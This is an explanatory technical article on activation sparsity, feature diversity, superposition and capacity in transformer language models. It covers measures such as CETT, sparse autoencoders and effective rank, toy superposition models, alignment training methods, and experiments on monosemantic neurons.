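# Activation sparsity, feature diversity and capacity in aligned language models

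## What do sparsity, feature diversity and capacity mean, and how are they measured?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, which produces a pretrained model. Most developers then produce an aligned model by training the pretrained model further, on example answers or on people's preferences between answers, so that it follows instructions and behaves as they intend.

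A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which change from layer to layer. Researchers disagree about what these numbers look like in a good model. Some expect better performance when only a few units respond to any given input and each unit stands for something distinct, while others expect it when many concepts share the same units. The disagreement involves sparsity, feature diversity and capacity, and each of these terms has several meanings. "Sparse" can describe neurons, weights or features. "Diverse" can mean that two inputs produce different activations, or that two neurons carry different information. "Capacity" sometimes means the number of parameters and sometimes means test scores. The terms need careful definitions because it is easy to mistake a result about one of these quantities for a result about another.

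### Neurons and activations

The models in question are transformers: stacks of layers, each with an attention block, where information moves between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes every token separately. Both blocks add their output to a running vector, the residual stream. In its older, ungated form the feed-forward block computes

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁) W₂

where x is the token's vector, W₁ is a matrix of learned weights that expands it into a longer list of hidden numbers, and W₂ is another matrix that brings the result back to the original length. Between the two matrices, the function max(0, z), known as ReLU (rectified linear unit), replaces every negative number with zero. A neuron is one position in the hidden list, and its activation is the number at that position for a given input.

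Most recent models use a gated block. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested several gated designs, including this one, which goes by the name SwiGLU:

FFN(x) = (SiLU(xW) ⊗ xV) W₂

The symbol ⊗ means entry-by-entry multiplication. SiLU(z) is z · σ(z), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. Each neuron has a gate, which comes from W, and a value, which comes from V, and its output is the product of the two. Because the gated block has a third matrix, Shazeer cut the number of hidden units by a third to keep the parameter count equal. Even so, SwiGLU lowered log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 1.677 with ReLU to 1.636. Shazeer had no explanation for the gain and credited it to "divine benevolence". *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still calls the theoretical reasons poorly understood. It lists Llama 3,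 DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models with SwiGLU blocks.

Changing the activation function greatly affects sparsity when it is measured by counting zeros. ReLU turns every negative input into an exact zero. SiLU turns −1 into about −0.27 and −5 into about −0.03, and for finite inputs it gives exactly zero only at zero itself. *ReLU Strikes Back* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2023) measured the share of zeros entering the block's output matrix in several pretrained models. It was 97% in OPT 6.7B, which uses ReLU, 1% in Falcon 7B, which uses a smooth function called GELU, and 0% in Llama 7B, which uses SiLU. All three functions have the form z · σ(βz), at least approximately, with β = 1 for SiLU, β of about 1.7 for GELU, and ReLU as the limit when β grows very large. Many of Llama's activations could be tiny without being zero, so the 0% does not mean that every neuron matters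 for every token.

### Activation sparsity and weight sparsity

Activation sparsity is the share of neurons that output zero, or contribute negligibly, for a given input. Papers usually report an average over many tokens and layers. Researchers can measure it by counting zeros when a model uses ReLU, but with SiLU or GELU they have to decide what counts as negligible. *ReLU² Wins* (2024) addresses this problem for the LLaMA-2 models.

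*Sparsing Law* (Luo, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of deciding which neurons contribute weakly. The output of a gated block is the sum of one vector nᵢ per neuron, where nᵢ is neuron i's gate activation times its value times its slice of the output matrix. Sparsity is the share of neurons whose contribution is weak. A crude rule treats a neuron as weak if its gate activation is below a small positive threshold ε. This works badly with SiLU because it counts every negative activation as weak, including those large in magnitude. Taking the absolute value fixes this, but a single ε rarely suits all the layers of a model.

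Their preferred rule uses a quantity called CETT (cumulative errors of tail truncation). For one layer, it works like this:

1. Compute the length of each neuron's contribution nᵢ.
2. Mark as weak every neuron whose length falls below ε.
3. Add up the contributions of the weak neurons and divide the length of that sum by the length of the block's full output. The result is the relative error from skipping them.
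4. Adjust ε until the error reaches a chosen level, which is the same for all layers.

Luo and colleagues then pick the error level at which perplexity on held-out text rises by 1%, and call the resulting sparsity figure CETT-PPL-1%. This is the most defensible of these rules because it defines negligible activations by how much removing them changes the block's output and worsens the model's predictions. It also changes the figures for ReLU models. In one with 0.8 billion parameters, 61% fewer neurons counted as active under CETT-PPL-1% than under the zero rule. Sparsity percentages from different papers therefore can't be compared without knowing which rule each one used.

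Weight sparsity is a property of the model's parameters. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to zero, so that in the sparsest models only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A zero weight is zero for every input. A zero activation belongs to one input, and the same neuron may fire on the next token. The same models had far milder activation sparsity, with 1 activation in 4 nonzero, which makes the gap between the two quantities easy to see. They are not unrelated, though: as the weights became sparser, the activations in the residual stream did too. (The residual stream is almost never exactly zero, so the team measured its sparsity by kurtosis, a statistic that is high when most values sit near zero and a few are large.)

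People use the word "sparsity" loosely. In mixture-of-experts models, for example, each token passes through only a few of many parallel feed-forward blocks. Luo and colleagues correctly class these models as a form of activation sparsity. Gao and colleagues, in their work on weight-sparse transformers, also correctly class them as weight-dense, because almost all of their weights are nonzero.

### Features and sparse autoencoders

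Neurons are easy to count, but a neuron may not match any concept a person would recognise. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, while one that responds to only one concept is called monosemantic. Many researchers therefore prefer to talk about features, which are properties of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is in Korean". They usually assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that this direction may involve many neurons. The directions can overlap, which lets a model represent more features than it has dimensions. This is called superposition.

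Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, write the assumption out. An activation vector x is approximately a sum

x ≈ α₁f₁ + α₂f₂ + … + αₘfₘ

in which each f is the direction of a feature and each α, never negative, is the strength of that feature in the input. For a typical input only a few of the α differ from zero, far fewer than x has dimensions. Feature sparsity refers to how few.

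Nobody has a list of a model's true features, so researchers try to learn one from the activations. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the basic design:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

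x̂ = Dz + b

The encoder matrix E turns the vector x into a much longer list z, whose entries are the SAE's latents. Each column of the decoder matrix D is a learned feature direction, and the decoder adds these columns together in the proportions given by z to produce x̂, a reconstruction of x. The vectors b and c are learned offsets. Training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

The squared error rewards accurate reconstruction, while the L1 penalty pushes latents toward zero with a strength set by λ. Researchers want to minimize L0, the number of nonzero latents per input, but L0 changes in jumps, so gradient-based training can't minimize it directly and L1 is used instead. However, the L1 penalty can fall without the latents becoming any sparser. Multiplying every decoder column by ten and dividing every latent by ten leaves the reconstruction unchanged but cuts the penalty to a tenth.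 *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains that holding every decoder direction at length 1 prevents this. L1 also shrinks latents that should be active. Gao and colleagues avoid both problems with a TopK autoencoder, which has no penalty and instead keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero, so the trainer chooses L0 directly.

The dictionaries can be very large. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 features, and the largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 had 16 million latents. The dictionaries also lose information. Replacing GPT-4's original activations with that SAE's reconstructions raised the model's prediction loss to that of a model with about 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

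The L0 of an SAE is not a reliable measure of how many features the model itself has active, partly for a statistical reason. On synthetic data with a known number of active features, Deng and colleagues found that counting the nonzero coefficients gave too high a number. They suggest dividing the sum of the coefficients by the largest coefficient instead. If an input has coefficients 1, 1 and 0.01, the count is 3 but the ratio is 2.01, which better reflects how small the third coefficient is. The ratio tracked the true number well up to about 20 active features and then levelled off.

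The more serious reason is that whoever trains the SAE chooses its L0. A TopK autoencoder with k = 32 reports at most 32 active latents on every input, so its L0 can't be used to tell whether later training made the model's features sparser. A poor choice of L0 also makes the SAE learn the wrong features. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed this with artificial data built from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the features exactly. With an L0 of 5, the latents blended features that tended to occur together. This blended dictionary had a lower reconstruction error (2.73) than the correct dictionary did under the same limit (4.88), so training pushes an SAE that is too sparse away from the correct features. For SAEs on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated that the best L0 was around 200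 in the layers they examined, while values under 100 are very common among published SAEs. They say their method is better at ruling out bad values than at finding the exact optimum.

A model can have activation sparsity without feature sparsity, even when only one neuron can be active at a time. Bricken and colleagues trained models with this constraint, which leaves no room for superposition, and still found polysemantic neurons. They explain this with an example of a single neuron that is either on or off and four equally common features, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts the next token perfectly after A and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is polysemantic and fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about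 0.69. A high percentage of silent neurons is therefore not evidence that each of the others represents a single concept.

### Measures of diversity

Feature diversity means how much representations differ across inputs, or how many independent directions they use. The activations can be arranged in a table with one row per input and one column per neuron.

Cosine similarity compares two rows u and v:

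cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity between two rows is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are orthogonal (at right angles) and −1 when they are opposite. Averaged over many pairs, it indicates how alike the model's responses to different inputs are. The correlation between two neurons is the cosine between their columns after subtracting each column's mean. A correlation near 1 means that the two neurons' activations rise and fall together across inputs, so one of the neurons is largely redundant. "Decorrelation" can mean reducing either measure, and a method that makes rows less similar may affect columns quite differently. SAE researchers also compute cosines between decoder directions, which involves no inputs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso do this to look for blended latents.

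Effective rank summarises the whole table in one number. Any table of numbers has a set of singular values s₁, s₂, …, which indicate how far its rows jointly extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Divide each by their total to get shares pₖ, and then

effective rank = exp(−Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ)

The sum, including its minus sign, is the entropy of the shares. If all the weight falls on one direction, the entropy is 0 and the effective rank is 1. If the weight is spread equally over K directions, the effective rank is K. Uneven spectra give values in between. The ordinary rank of a matrix counts every direction with a nonzero singular value, however small, so rounding error can inflate it. A very small singular value barely changes the effective rank.

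Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) gave the measure its popular name in *RankMe*. They wanted to predict how well image models trained without labels would do on later tasks. Across 110 models, a high effective rank seemed necessary but not sufficient for good results. They warn that RankMe should only be used to compare runs of the same method, so a higher effective rank can't be taken as a sign of a better model when the training methods differ.

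The formula also varies between papers. Garrido and colleagues use the singular values of the raw table. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, also call their measure for language models RankMe, but they assume that each column has had its mean subtracted and use the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are proportional to the squares of the singular values. Squaring increases the shares of the dominant directions. Singular values of 3 and 1 give shares of 0.75 and 0.25 and an effective rank of 1.75, while their squares, 9 and 1, give shares of 0.9 and 0.1 and an effective rank of 1.38. *LAYERSCOPE* (2026) reports both versions under separate names, which seems right. Some papers instead use a related measure, the participation ratio 1/Σpₖ². *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear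 recurrent neural networks* (2024) notes that this ratio never exceeds the entropy-based figure for the same shares, and that the two are equal when K shares are equal and the rest are zero.

### Four inputs and four neurons

Four patterns of activation across four inputs and four neurons show how sparsity and diversity relate. The effective rank in the table is Garrido and colleagues' uncentred version.

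| Pattern | Activation vectors of the four inputs | Zeros | Cosine between inputs | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs fire the same neuron | (1, 0, 0, 0) four times | 75% | 1 | 1 |
| Each input fires its own neuron | (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0, 1) | 75% | 0 | 4 |
| Identical dense vectors | (1, 1, 1, 1) four times | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| Orthogonal dense vectors | (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1), (1, −1, −1, 1) | 0% | 0 | 4 |

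When all inputs fire the same neuron, the singular values are 2, 0, 0 and 0, so all the weight lies on one direction and the effective rank is 1. When each input fires its own neuron, the singular values are 1, 1, 1 and 1, so each direction has a share of one quarter, the entropy is ln 4 and the effective rank is 4. Both tables have 12 zeros among their 16 entries. The dense vectors show the same contrast with no zeros. Their singular values are 4, 0, 0 and 0 if the vectors are identical, and 2, 2, 2 and 2 if they are orthogonal. In this example, neither sparsity nor diversity can be inferred from the other.

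The choice of measure still matters. If each of four inputs activates only its own neuron, any two inputs have a cosine of 0, but any two neurons have a correlation of −1/3 because they never fire together. Subtracting the column means first, as Li and colleagues do, reduces the effective rank from 4 to 3 for two of the patterns. It also turns identical vectors into all zeros, for which effective rank is undefined.

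Dense vectors need negative entries to be orthogonal, because two vectors of positive numbers always have a positive dot product. A gated block can produce negative values, but a ReLU block cannot. With ReLU, four inputs on four neurons can therefore be mutually orthogonal only if each input activates a single neuron of its own, so perfect diversity requires 75% sparsity. Diversity can still be substantial without any sparsity. The vectors (2, 1, 1, 1), (1, 2, 1, 1), (1, 1, 2, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 2) contain no zeros or negative numbers, and their effective rank is about 2.9 out of a possible 4. The cosine between any two of them is 0.86, so a researcher who looked only at cosines would call them nearly identical.

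### Three senses of capacity

Capacity, in the sense of model size, is the number of parameters. This can be ambiguous for a weight-sparse model, because its total parameter count is much larger than its nonzero count. Gao and colleagues widened their weight-sparse transformers while holding the number of nonzero weights fixed, and prediction improved. Those models grew by total count but not by nonzero count.

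Capacity can mean performance, measured by test scores or prediction loss. In the weight-sparse work, "capability" means pretraining loss, which is a sensible measure for small models of Python code but weak evidence of whether an aligned model follows instructions. Claims that sparsity reduces capacity usually use the word in this sense.

Feature capacity is the share of a dimension that a representation gives to one feature. For features with directions of length 1, a common formula divides 1 by the sum of the squared dot products between the feature's direction and every feature direction, including its own. A feature orthogonal to all the others gets 1/1, a whole dimension. Two features that share an axis but point in opposite directions each get 1/(1 + 1), or half a dimension. Feature capacity can change while the parameter count stays fixed, and dividing dimensions evenly among features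 does not necessarily produce the best test scores. Some authors confusingly also link effective rank to capacity. Li and colleagues, for example, say that the geometry of representations reflects a model's "expressive capacity".

### How developers align a model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on prompts paired with good responses, raising the probability of each token in those responses. It uses the same kind of objective as pretraining, but on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts.

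Preference training starts from comparisons: for a prompt x, people (or another model) preferred response y⁺ to response y⁻. The older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first fits a separate reward model to these comparisons and then trains the language model to earn a high reward without drifting too far from where it began. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced, skips the separate reward model. It defines an implicit reward from the language model's own probabilities π and those of a frozen reference copy π₀, usually the model after SFT:

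r(x, y) = β ln( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

The reward margin is the difference r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻), and the loss, averaged over the comparisons, is

loss = −ln σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

When training starts, π equals π₀, so the margin is 0 and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one. The margin becomes 0.1 × ln 4, or about 0.14, and the loss falls to about 0.63. The margin can also grow while both probabilities fall, as long as the probability of the rejected response falls by a larger factor. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) describes β as balancing the expected reward against divergence from the initial model. A larger β keeps the model closer to its reference. The loss has no term for neurons or features, so any effect DPO has on sparsity or diversity is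 a by-product unless someone adds such a term.

Basic DPO trains a model on a fixed set of responses. In online reinforcement learning, the model generates new responses during training, these are scored, and the high-scoring ones are made more likely. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) compares each response's reward with a baseline predicted by a second network, the value network, and limits how far any single update can change the model's probabilities. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) needs no value network because it samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline.

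In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program computes the reward by checking the response, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or running unit tests on code. RLVR refers to the source of the reward, so it can be used with either PPO or GRPO, which are methods for updating the model based on rewards.

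## How can sparse features let a model represent more concepts than it has neurons?

A space with m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with m. A model can therefore hold more features than it has neurons by giving each feature one of these nearly perpendicular directions, an arrangement called superposition. Superposition causes interference, which means that reading one feature also picks up a little of the others. Interference is less of a problem when features are rare, because two features that share space will seldom be active together. For example, very few sentences mention any given person or chemical compound.

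### A small network that stores extra features

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated this with a network small enough to draw. Its input x is a list of n artificial features, each of which is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to compress the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then recover it:

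h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W, written Wᵢ, is the direction of feature i in the smaller space, and b is a learned offset. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, with each feature weighted by an importance the experimenters choose.

The number of features the network stored in two dimensions, out of five, depended on how sparse they were. When the features were always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon.

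The same network without the final ReLU never gains from storing more than m features. Its loss has roughly the form

loss ≈ Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features, and the second grows as their directions overlap. ReLU changes the second sum. If feature i alone is active, at strength 1, its interference with feature j becomes Iⱼ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bⱼ)². This is zero whenever the two directions have a negative dot product and bⱼ is zero, and a slightly negative bⱼ can cancel a small positive overlap. Most of the remaining cost comes from inputs with two or more active features.

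The simplest case has two equally important features sharing one dimension, with directions 1 and −1. An input of (0.8, 0) gives h = 0.8, and the network recovers (0.8, 0) exactly. An input of (0.8, 0.5) gives h = 0.3, and the network outputs (0.3, 0), which is wrong for both features. Without sharing, the first feature gets the whole dimension and the network always guesses the average value of the second. If each feature is present independently with probability p, the expected squared error is p²/3 with sharing (with b at zero) and p/3 − p²/4 without it. When both features are always present, sharing gives four times as much error. At p = 0.01, it gives about one hundredth as much. The errors are equal at p = 4/7, or about 57%.

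### Three features in two dimensions

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, give the formula for feature capacity in a form that also covers directions whose length is not 1:

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

A feature that the model doesn't represent has a capacity of 0. The capacities of all the features can't add up to more than the number of dimensions.

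A model can represent three features in a plane as directions of length 1, at 120 degrees to one another. The dot product of any two is cos 120° = −1/2, so each feature has a capacity of 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. The total is 2, so the three features use up both dimensions.

The toy network recovers any one of these features perfectly when it is active alone, because the other two each receive −1/2 and ReLU turns that into zero. If two features are active at strength 1, the network recovers each at strength 1/2. If all three are active at strength 1, their directions cancel and the network outputs zero for each.

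How much this matters depends on how often two or more features are present at once. If each of the three features is present with probability 0.5, independently of the others, at least two are present half the time, and the arrangement works badly. If the probability is 0.01, at least two are present about 0.03% of the time.

Real features don't occur independently, which can help or hurt. Elhage and colleagues found that networks tended to represent features that never appeared together in opposite directions, and features that always appeared together in orthogonal ones. In one network with 10 dimensions and two groups of 10 co-occurring features, the features within each group were nearly orthogonal, so the overlap was mostly between groups. As superposition formed, the networks also became more than three times as vulnerable to small input changes designed to cause errors.

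### Which features get a dimension of their own

Scherlis and colleagues analyze how training divides a fixed number of dimensions among many features, where a feature's capacity is the fraction of a dimension it gets. At the optimum, moving a little capacity from one partly represented feature to another can't reduce the loss, so the marginal benefit of capacity is the same for all partly represented features. A feature gets a whole dimension if its marginal benefit is still above that common level when it already has one, and it gets nothing if even its first bit of capacity would bring less than that level.

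They solve the problem exactly for a small network whose neurons square their inputs. The network has to compute Σ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The answer depends on the kurtosis k of the features, which is higher when they are rarer, and on a threshold λ set by the number of dimensions available:

- If vᵢ is above λ, the feature gets a dimension of its own.
- If vᵢ is below 2λ/(k − 1), the network ignores it.
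- If vᵢ is in between, the feature gets a fraction of a dimension and shares.

When k is 3 or less, features don't share dimensions, and the most important features take all of them. For features that are uniformly distributed around zero when present, k is 1.8/p, so sharing requires p to be below 0.6. At p = 0.5, features share dimensions only if their importance is between 0.77λ and λ. At p = 0.01, the range is from about 0.01λ to λ, so features of very different importance can share dimensions.

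Larger networks plausibly follow the same general pattern, where important features are represented separately and minor ones share dimensions or are left out, but the details depend on the model. When Scherlis and colleagues ran Elhage's network with six features in three dimensions, even a feature orders of magnitude more important than the rest could share dimensions with others. The budgeting argument also assumes that giving a feature more capacity never increases the loss.

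### Sparse features can keep many neurons busy

The numbers in h aren't neurons in the usual sense. If we rotate h and rotate W to match, the network's output doesn't change, so no axis is special. The residual stream of a transformer is similar. In a feed-forward block, the activation function acts on each axis separately, which makes those axes special and makes features more likely to align with them.

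Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer of their toy network and trained it on ten features with five neurons. Every neuron represented a single feature when each feature was present at least half the time. When each feature was present 4% of the time or less, every feature corresponded to one of the ten possible pairs of neurons.

If each of ten features is represented by a different pair of five neurons, one active feature turns on two neurons. Each neuron belongs to four pairs, so if it fires whenever any of its four features is present, and each is present 4% of the time, it fires on about 15% of inputs. A neuron that helped represent 400 features, each present 1% of the time, would fire on 98% of inputs. A model can therefore have very sparse features and almost no activation sparsity. Silencing neurons in such a model would change how it spreads features over neurons,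 which is different from making fewer features active.

### Orthogonal features can leave neurons polysemantic

A model without superposition can still have polysemantic neurons. Suppose that two features have the directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 in a layer of two neurons. The directions are orthogonal, so each feature has a capacity of 1 and there is no superposition. But the first neuron receives an input of 0.71 when either feature is active at strength 1, so it responds to both. Rotating the directions by 45 degrees would give each feature its own neuron without changing any capacity, so the capacity formula doesn't measure this kind of polysemanticity.

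Another of Elhage's experiments showed that activation functions encourage features to align with neurons. The model had to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons, which requires the hidden ReLU. When the features were always present, each neuron represented one feature. When each feature was present 10% of the time, a few neurons were slightly polysemantic, and when each was present 0.1% of the time, all of them were highly polysemantic.

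Superposition isn't the only cause of polysemantic neurons. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) cites work by Lecomte and colleagues showing that a network's random starting weights can produce them even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Bricken and colleagues studied models in which only one neuron is active at a time, and they attribute the polysemantic neurons in those models to cross-entropy, the loss used in language modelling. Under squared error, a monosemantic solution can do as well as a polysemantic one, and sometimes better. Since the toy networks above all use squared error, they may understate how polysemantic a language model's neurons will be.

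### Superposition and model width

If superposition lets a model store more, it might also explain why larger language models predict text better. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) tested this in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, using a version of Elhage's network. They used 10,240 features, some much more frequent than others, and varied the width m from 8 to 1,024. They controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay, a training setting that normally shrinks weights at each step. Positive weight decay gave weak superposition, while negative weight decay, which pushed every feature's vector toward length 1, gave strong superposition.

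With weak superposition, a network of width m stores roughly the m most frequent features and ignores the rest. Its loss is proportional to the total frequency of the ignored features, so the benefit of extra width depends on how quickly frequency falls with rank. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss ideally falls as 1/m^(α−1). For α = 1.2, doubling the width reduces the loss by only 13%.

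With strong superposition, the network represents every feature and the loss comes from overlaps. Geometry limits how small these can be. Among ν directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the largest overlap is at least

√( (ν − m) / (m(ν − 1)) )

For three directions in a plane, this limit on overlap is 1/2, which the 120-degree arrangement achieves. When ν is much larger than m, the limit approaches 1/√m. The loss depends on the square of the overlap, so it should fall as 1/m, halving when the width doubles. Liu and colleagues fitted exponents of 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89 for three very different frequency distributions, all close to the predicted 1. The loss fell faster, with an exponent near 2(α − 1), when a few features dominated the distribution (α above about 1.5). They observed this rule in their experiments but could not derive it.

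They then turned to four families of language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with up to about 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and took its direction from the language-model head, the final matrix that converts the residual stream into a score for every token. The head has tens of thousands of tokens to represent in at most a few thousand dimensions. Every token had a direction of nonzero length, and the average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m, though the data were too noisy for a fitted line. They also measured prediction loss on four collections of text and fitted

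L = C/m^a + L₀

where L₀ is a separate constant for each combination of model family and text collection, to absorb whatever does not depend on model size. The fit gave a = 0.91 ± 0.04. A separate estimate from published results on the Chinchilla models gave 0.88 ± 0.06.

These exponents are near 1, although 0.91 falls short of 1 by more than twice its stated error. The match is suggestive, but other theories also predict that loss falls as 1/m. The wider models were usually deeper too, so width alone can't account for the trend. Liu and colleagues argue that limited width and limited depth should contribute about equally to the loss in well-proportioned models, and that the two contributions would then shrink together, but they don't know how the depth contribution behaves. There are far more tokens than dimensions, so a head that distinguishes them all can hardly avoid superposition. Finding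 superposition in the head is therefore weak evidence about concepts in the feed-forward layers. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, rightly concludes that the measurements don't identify what drives the loss across the whole network. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) cites two later papers by Liu and co-authors as further experimental support for the 1/m law.

In the toy network, strong superposition gave lower loss than weak superposition at the same width, and Liu and colleagues suggest that developers should encourage it. Elhage and colleagues agree that superposition probably helps when the number of neurons is fixed, but they point out that the real constraint is usually computation. If silent neurons required no computation, a developer could split each polysemantic neuron into several dedicated ones without adding computation, and superposition might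 lose its advantage.

### Open questions about aligned models

None of these experiments compares a model before and after preference training. Liu and colleagues measured prediction loss on ordinary text. They note that models with the same loss but different amounts of superposition might differ in reasoning or in how well reinforcement learning works on them.

Preference training could plausibly change how a model arranges its features. It makes some features more important, such as those that distinguish polite refusals from rude ones, and changes how often others occur. In the toy models, changes like these alter the best way to divide dimensions among features. But Elhage and colleagues also found that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, does not easily move a model from one geometric arrangement to another. A short period of further training might therefore leave most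 of a pretrained model's arrangement in place, and the theory gives no estimate of how much would change. Neither squared error nor the analysis of overlaps covers DPO's loss, which also depends on the relative probabilities of whole responses.

A more basic uncertainty is whether features are directions at all. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) warns that this assumption may not hold in realistic settings. Experimenters choose the features in the toy networks and know how often each one occurs, but in a language model they have to estimate both, usually with an SAE, before they can calculate any feature's capacity.

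## Do models perform better with more single-concept neurons or fewer?

Superposition theory predicts that a network with too few neurons performs best when rare features share them. In *Learning from Emergence*, Wang, Di and colleagues (2024) argue that large models perform well partly because they have fewer single-concept (monosemantic) neurons than small ones, and that developers should suppress these neurons during training. Other researchers have instead built models from more specialised parts. Their results range from an enormous loss in performance to a gain on noisy data, depending on the design.

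Claims about model size are correlational, since large models differ from small ones in many other ways. The rest of the evidence comes from interventions, in which researchers remove neurons or change a model's architecture or training. Nearly all of it concerns pretrained models or models fine-tuned for one narrow task. The only performance test that starts from an aligned model is a fine-tuning experiment on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

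### Removing a "French" neuron

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) used sparse probes to look for single-concept (monosemantic) neurons. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a text, such as its language, from a model's activations. A sparse probe can use only k neurons, and if it predicts well with k = 1, a single neuron carries most of the relevant information. The team trained probes for more than 100 features on seven Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on the same text.

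They found neurons that seemed to fire only on French, only on Go code, or only on patent documents. Fixing a French neuron at zero raised the prediction loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model, but only 0.2% in the largest. Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they repeated the experiment on three Pythia models, and took it as a hint that monosemantic neurons matter less as models grow. They hypothesised that the decline of these neurons is a key reason larger models perform better.

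Redundancy explains the French result at least as well. The largest model has about 524,000 neurons, 44 times as many as the smallest model's roughly 12,000, and removing one neuron had an effect 40 times smaller. We would expect roughly this if the same share of neurons handled French in both models and each contributed equally. The match may be partly luck, because the effects of removing several neurons need not add up. The large model could have dozens of French neurons, some near copies and others specific to French nouns or verbs. Removing one would then do little harm, even though the large model had more single-concept neurons than the small one.

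A better experiment would find all the French neurons in each model and remove them together. Finding them all with sparse probes is difficult. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a probe that selects the smallest useful set of neurons can miss important ones that duplicate each other, and they suggest pruning repeatedly to find the rest.

Their own results on size are mixed, but on average they count against Wang's hypothesis. Larger models tended to need fewer neurons to represent a feature. This trend was clearest for programming languages and facts about people, while the number needed for parts of speech and compound words changed little. Some simple text features, such as capitalisation, were if anything represented more sparsely in the smallest models.

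Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a larger model has room to give a rarer feature its own neuron, but can also split a broad feature into narrow ones. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a large model has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and online posts written in capitals for emphasis. No single neuron in the large model predicts capital letters well, so a probe measures less sparsity even though each neuron is more specific.

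It is also very hard to prove that a neuron is monosemantic. One neuron had an F1 score above 0.95 (a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms against misses) for predicting whether a token came from the title of a scientific paper. But in ordinary text, less than half of its activations were on titles. The rest were on section headings, which were too rare among the randomly chosen comparison tokens to affect the score.

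### A score that measures rarity

Probes need labelled examples and a finished model. Wang and colleagues wanted to detect monosemantic neurons during training, so they defined a Monosemantic Scale that needs neither. If z is a neuron's activation on a new input, and z̄ and S² are the mean and variance of its earlier activations, the score is

φ(z) = (z − z̄)² / S²

The score is based on the reasoning that a monosemantic neuron should deviate strongly from its mean, but only rarely, because any one feature is rare in a large dataset. It takes little compute because it requires only a running mean and variance for each neuron.

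Suppose a neuron outputs 1 when it fires and 0 otherwise, and has fired on 1 of 100 inputs. Its mean is 0.01 and its variance is also about 0.01, so a new firing scores 0.99² / 0.01, or about 98. If it had fired on 50 of the 100 inputs, the mean would be 0.5, the variance about 0.25, and the score about 1. In general, such a neuron scores about (1 − p)/p when it fires, where p is the share of inputs it fires on.

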